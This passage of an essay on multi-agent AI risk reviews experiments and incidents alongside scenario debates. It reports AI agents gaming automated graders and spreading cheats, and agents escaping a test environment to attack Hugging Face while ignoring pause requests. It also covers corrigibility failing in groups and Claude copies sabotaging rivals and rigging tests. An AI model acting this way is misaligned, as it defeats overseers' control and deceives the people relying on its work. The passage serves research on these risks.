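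Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. An accepted cheat seems to show other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejected one still shows them how. Warnings from honest agents were more effective, provided they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and a second to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

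In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to start cheating spreading. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents gave no warnings, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Elsewhere, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had begun with an empty record. Fresh agents that took over with only written notes cheated at a rate of 39%. The habit mostly stayed within the conversation because the models' weights never changed.

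Google DeepMind observed something similar in a less controlled setting. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, some of them unsolved. The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a library that published every successful proof. The researchers forbade cheating and told the agents that any attempt to cheat would be rejected. The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34.

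Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, including five that had hesitated at first. Another 24 objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed the flaw. Objectors therefore outnumbered cheaters among the agents that knew about it, a much better result than most of Vaid's. The objectors warned their peers, filed complaints and, in one case, went on strike. None of it worked, because nobody was reading the complaints during the run and the agents had no power to remove a false proof. Each problem also closed as soon as an agent submitted an accepted answer, so honest work became increasingly pointless. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs. It also reports the researchers' view that cutting communication would not have prevented the cheating, but would have stopped honest agents from discovering it. Ngo's argument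 would support using a library like the one in this run to share knowledge, but here the library spread the fraud as well as the evidence of it.

The most serious case happened outside any planned experiment on groups, in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began exchanging messages without permission, escaped the test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and found that 700 of them took part in the attack.

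OpenAI describes agents that divided up the work, traded help, and sometimes dropped their own tasks to work on the group's. One stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to join. Members also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, so the group did not work smoothly as a single intelligence. Claim 6 predicts that owners will connect their copies because doing so is useful, but here the agents connected themselves, against the owner's wishes, for much the same reason. They mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 700 may have been unusually willing to join.

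### Does any of this change alignment research?

One reader objected in the comments that claims 5 to 8 gave no reason to move beyond the single-AGI paradigm. The reader said they were reasons for people working on AI governance to think about multiple systems, which those people had always done. This reader defined alignment narrowly, as making sure that your AI system is not working against you, which excludes the behaviour of other people's systems. The exchange was the longest in the comments and led Ngo to reword his opening line.

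Ngo replied that each of the four claims changes which parts of alignment deserve attention. He wrote that you might trust one system without being confident that 1,000 copies of it working together would not act against you. An AI that behaves well in nearly every situation may also be less reassuring given that people design threats to be extreme. He said claim 5 had already helped move researchers away from agent foundations, the abstract study of what ideal agents would do. But he did not think claim 6, which he supported, should change alignment research very much.

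The other reader was not satisfied, and argued that the further problems raised in claims 7 and 8 might be more important than alignment but would not change what alignment researchers should do. If engineered diseases turned out to be the nearer danger, people might reasonably switch to biosecurity, but it would be confusing to call this a move from an AGI paradigm to an "emerging technologies paradigm". The reader added that the shift Ngo credited to claim 5 had not been towards studying groups. Ngo accepted this as "straightforwardly correct", with the reservation that stopping AIs from making threats is partly an alignment problem.

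Ngo may have conceded too much. The example of the 1,000 copies was his best point, but he later weakened it by telling Filan that copies of an aligned AGI would be aligned too. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) has since shown how a safety property, corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off), can hold for each agent but fail for the group.

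The starting point is an earlier model of one agent and one human. The agent can take an action, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u*, but the agent can only estimate it. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, so an uncertain agent has a reason to wait. The agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

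Humans make mistakes, though, so waiting has a downside. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human is more reliable. If σ and β are both 1, the limit on |μ| is 0.5.

Now suppose that two agents each control an advertising campaign, under one manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if run alone, and the other's to be worth −0.48. Both are corrigible, since 0.48 is below the limit. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's plus 0.6 times the second's. The agents' expected payoffs, with agent 1's first, are these:

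| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41 rather than 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching as well (0.10 rather than 0.03). Scrapping a campaign is worse for its agent in each of these cases. So both launch without asking, to avoid the risk that the manager runs only the other campaign. By their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited.

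This example depends on the agents disagreeing. Copies of one AGI might agree about everything and still fail to wait. Suppose both agents expect 0.4 from each campaign, and running the two together brings a bonus of 0.15. An agent that expects the other to launch will value its own launch at 0.55, which is over the limit, so it will not wait. The other agent can reason the same way. Corrigibility carries over to groups of any size when the values of the actions simply add up, but Agrawal and colleagues found that even small departures from this can break it.

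The model has only one human, and the agents want what that human wants. Rival owners or hostile AIs therefore can't explain the failure, which makes it hard to treat as a governance problem. The agents still count as aligned on the commenter's narrow definition, since neither is working against the manager, but the manager has lost control of them. The model is heavily simplified, with agents that choose simultaneously, never communicate and don't update their beliefs. OpenAI's agents talked constantly, so the July incident doesn't test the model, although Anderson treats both as cases of safety failing to carry over from individuals to groups.

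Vaid concluded from the experiments that developers should test models while the models can see the graded work of other agents. OpenAI has gone further and is building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents.

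## Claims 7 and 8: failures of coordination, and conflict

### Claim 7: many owners, many AIs

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger start from the fragility of human life. People need oxygen, clean water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most of the ways a very powerful technology could transform the Earth would therefore kill everyone, unless people deliberately kept the changes within safe limits. That takes coordinated effort, and if many developers and users each control part of the technology, nobody may be responsible for it.

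For example, Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks one important cognitive ability. Group B then publishes an open-source algorithm, which A's system finds and uses to gain that ability. The resulting system combines both groups' work, but neither group made it safe. In a slower failure, autonomous corporations take over finance, manufacturing and mining until they can run a growing economy without people. Humans then have nothing to offer in trade, and so no influence over what the corporations do to the environment.

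Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) added a numerical argument. Suppose that people carry out some operation with AI a million times, and that any one of those operations could cause human extinction. For even a 55% chance of surviving them all, each operation must be about 99.99994% safe. Reliability that is ample for one company's product could therefore be far too low for the world as a whole. The calculation assumes that a single failure is enough to cause extinction and that nobody can contain it.

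Critch and Krueger gave evidence both for and against the view that the owners of powerful AIs would coordinate well enough to avoid disaster. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the First World War, armies used machine guns and mustard gas before their leaders had understood what these weapons would do. The other pessimistic example was the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all in less than half an hour.

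According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and the selling by high-frequency trading algorithms that followed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that later research found the algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting brief imbalances in the market. The example suits claim 7 because no trader's system had to malfunction or turn against its owner. Newer systems could also worsen a crash. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), 400 trading agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved.

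But the market recovered within the hour, and nobody died. One commenter on Ngo's essay was surprised that Critch had chosen this example, and suggested the times when states nearly started a nuclear war by mistake. Those near-misses are a better analogy, since the stakes are high enough and the weapons do what their owners built them to do. They are also somewhat reassuring, because so many near-misses without a war suggest that people try very hard to avoid the worst outcome. AIs serving different people might be better than governments at coordinating, but they would also have more destructive technology, and there could be thousands of owners able to destroy the world.

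Another commenter thought the evidence for failures unique to groups of AIs was thin. Researchers mostly placed learning agents in social dilemmas and watched them fail to cooperate, assuming they would find something important and new. The commenter doubted that anyone had looked closely enough to know. Manheim agreed, and doubted that people would detect such failures if they happened. So the lack of observed disasters is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't support claim 7 either.

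### The production web

Ngo had asked for an explanation of how aligned AIs could cause a catastrophe together. Almost three months later, Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI being the cause. The main one has six steps:

1. Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Businesses that don't use it fall behind.
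2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
3. Software and robots replace nearly all of the web's human workers, who receive generous payments.
4. The companies sell excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to show in court that they harm anyone. They also stop using ordinary banks, which leaves regulators without records to check.
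5. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone realises the truth, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't shut them down.
6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changed the details. Engineers might lose their jobs before managers, or banks might automate instead of being left behind. Countries with strict regulations might relax them after watching less strict countries grow rich. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates fastest. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will keep going even if one of them wanders off. Similarly, aligning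 or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the process.

Christiano replied that the companies in the story seem to be misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate, trade and invest just as aggressively, and then give them the proceeds. He asked why its AI chief executive would not tell the board what was happening. He also asked why, if food and oxygen were running out, the AI would not put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

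Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive regularly checks its decisions with the board. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the meetings, but a company that kept them alone would lose out to the others. Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants to be a central example of misalignment.

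They also disagreed about how much competition would disadvantage companies that continue to care about people. Christiano thought the disadvantage was tiny. He estimated that if everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world's wealth will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is only about 31%, which strengthens his point. Critch expected the disadvantage to be larger early on, when a faster, less scrupulous group within one country could force rival countries to copy it.

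Carl Shulman, another researcher, argued that honest AI advisers would warn governments that they and everyone else were about to die, and that the few governments powerful enough to make companies slow down would then have every reason to do so. He said the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought this unlikely. Critch estimated a 10% or higher chance of extinction this century through a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI power. He later estimated a 50% chance of extinction from interactions among AIs in the years after people have built individually safe AGI.

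In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) described how he thought things might go wrong if alignment turned out to be hard. In the story, society supervises its machines competently, which works for a while and then fails. He said that every machine in the story was misaligned, and that the story was not about helpful machines kept from helping by how they interacted.

The production web is therefore only part of the explanation Ngo wanted. Critch explained why owners might knowingly accept less control over their AIs, but not how the disaster could happen if they kept full control.

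Critch's shorter "flash war" story comes closer. Two hostile countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. A commenter offered a version without the malfunction, in which the military AIs are loyal but bad at bargaining. They commit themselves to instant retaliation and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is safe. A crisis then triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over so much control to such incompetent systems, or that an AI this powerful would be so bad at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might assume a system that outperforms them at most things must be good at this too.

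### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to society as a whole. They argue that incremental progress in AI could erode people's influence over the economy and other major social systems until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or an openly hostile AI.

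*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument of this kind. Economies, states and cultures currently need human labour, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people some power, since they can stop working, shop elsewhere or vote a government out. These checks weaken as AI takes over what people used to provide. For instance, a government that lives on taxes from workers must keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative, but no longer needs to once nearly all its revenue comes from automated companies.

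This answers Ngo's question better than the production web does. Each AI can do exactly what its owner asks, and each owner can benefit from replacing people, but the combined effect is harmful, as in any social dilemma. The slow build-up could also still end quickly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of the flash crash, when the market fell in minutes after a move to automated trading that had taken years made this possible.

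*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose power. But AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and working legal systems, and a society in serious trouble might not keep them all running. Progress could then slow before people had permanently lost control.

Shulman's objection to the production web also applies here. People would start with votes, property and honest AI advisers, which they could use to tax automated companies and share the proceeds. Ngo's doubt therefore remains, because it is still unclear why people who can see the danger would let themselves lose power. Perhaps each country would fear falling behind if it acted alone. Kulveit and colleagues think prevention will require international coordination and comprehensive regulation, so their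 argument depends on how hard these are to achieve.

The stories differ in what they require of the AIs:

| Story | What goes wrong | Must the AIs be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Flash war | A false alarm sets off automatic retaliation | No, but the countries must already be threatening each other |
| Flash war without a malfunction | Loyal AIs make commitments that they wrongly believe are safe | No, but they must be bad at bargaining |
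| Production web | Companies give up human checks to stay competitive | Yes, according to Christiano; only somewhat, according to Critch |
| Christiano's own story | Supervision works at first, then fails | Yes, all of them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions no longer need people | No, AIs that obey their owners are enough |

### Claim 8: threats that fail

Extortion is one of the main subjects of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. A threat combines a demand with a penalty for refusing. If the target gives in, the threatener has no reason to impose the penalty, so the worst harm comes when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

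Suppose an AI threatens to destroy something worth 100 to its target unless the target hands over 10. The target does better by refusing if it thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the threat is real. But the threatener may have bound itself to follow through, because nobody would give in otherwise. In that case the target loses 100, even though its refusal was reasonable.

Anyone threatening an AI that cares only about collecting stamps would threaten its stamps, which need not harm people. If the AI were successfully aligned, they would threaten human welfare instead. Alignment could therefore make a failed threat much worse for people, although an AI that shares human values would also be less likely to make such threats itself.

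Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center, used a bargaining game to show how two agents can fail to reach a deal even when one has studied the other carefully. As Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter describes it, a proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The proposer has watched this responder play many rounds and has seen it reject every offer under $4.

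The responder may be building a reputation for toughness so that people make it better offers later, or it may have committed itself to always refusing less than $4. Both explanations fit the record, and watching more repeated games will not distinguish them. They predict different behavior only when the players play a single round with no future games to consider. A responder that was building a reputation will then accept $1, since that is better than nothing, while a committed one will refuse. If the proposer wrongly assumes that the responder was building a reputation and offers $1, both get nothing, whereas an offer of $4 would have given the responder $4 and the proposer $6.

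The proposer's choice can be reasonable. Offering $4 earns it a certain $6, while offering $1 earns it $9 if the reputation explanation is right and nothing otherwise. The low offer is therefore better on average if the proposer is more than two-thirds sure of that explanation. But the same mistake could be disastrous if, instead of the $10 being lost, the responder carried out a threat it had committed itself to.

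As a remedy, Clifton proposes that the agents first talk and agree on what game they are playing. But each has a reason to lie. For example, a responder with no commitment would like the proposer to think it has one. Clifton therefore suggests that an agent should refuse to continue if the other's description of the game differs too much from its own. This catches large lies, but it may also prevent honest agents with very different beliefs from reaching an agreement.

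Researchers have also proposed surrogate goals, which would make threats less harmful instead of less common. Designers would give an AI an extra goal of preventing something harmless, such as the creation of a particular worthless object, and make it care about this as much as about the things people value. A threatener could then get the same concessions by threatening to make the object, and if the AI refused and the threatener followed through, nobody would suffer. This works only if threateners believe that the AI really cares about the object and have no reason to prefer the original target.

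One commenter on Ngo's essay thought that failed bargaining could also be a considerable source of existential risk, and suspected that people underestimate how hard it is for agents to get along, even very competent ones. The flash war is an example of a conflict that would fit both claims. Others were more hopeful that aligned AIs could solve the problem themselves, since an AI has reason to become more cooperative if it thinks its rivals might do the same. That would require AIs to be good at bargaining before the first serious conflict.

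### What experiments and experts add

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AIs into three types. In miscoordination, agents fail to work together even though their goals are compatible. In conflict, agents with different goals harm one another when another outcome would have been better for both. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways that people don't want, as the vending-machine cartels did. Anderson warns that reducing one type can increase another. For example, agents that stick firmly to their own tasks are harder to recruit into a rogue group, but may also fight harder when their tasks clash.

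In 2026, Anthropic tested conflict directly by having three copies of the same Claude model translate one piece of software from Python, each into a different programming language. The copies had no information about each other. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed the malicious code and asked for a human to intervene.

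The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. But Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make agents gentler. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers abandoned what their users had asked for.

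A separate experiment showed how agents can ruin a shared resource without any hostility. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

These results make the early steps of claims 7 and 8 more plausible. The agents fought after receiving ordinary instructions, without anyone giving them a desire for power. But the researchers had deliberately made those instructions incompatible, and the agents were fighting over a test system that people could restore. A catastrophe would also require control of something dangerous, events too fast or too well hidden for people to stop, and irreparable damage, none of which the experiments tested. The attack on Hugging Face reached real systems but did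 not cause harm close to that scale.

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Over three rounds, the experts gave anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and could change their answers. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics, meaning races in which companies or states release unsafe AI to get ahead, would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7%. These figures are opinions, and they concern races between developers more than clashes between finished AIs. They also cover much smaller disasters than the ones Critch has in mind, because the study counted as a catastrophe either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, about a tenth of what the stock market briefly lost in the flash crash.
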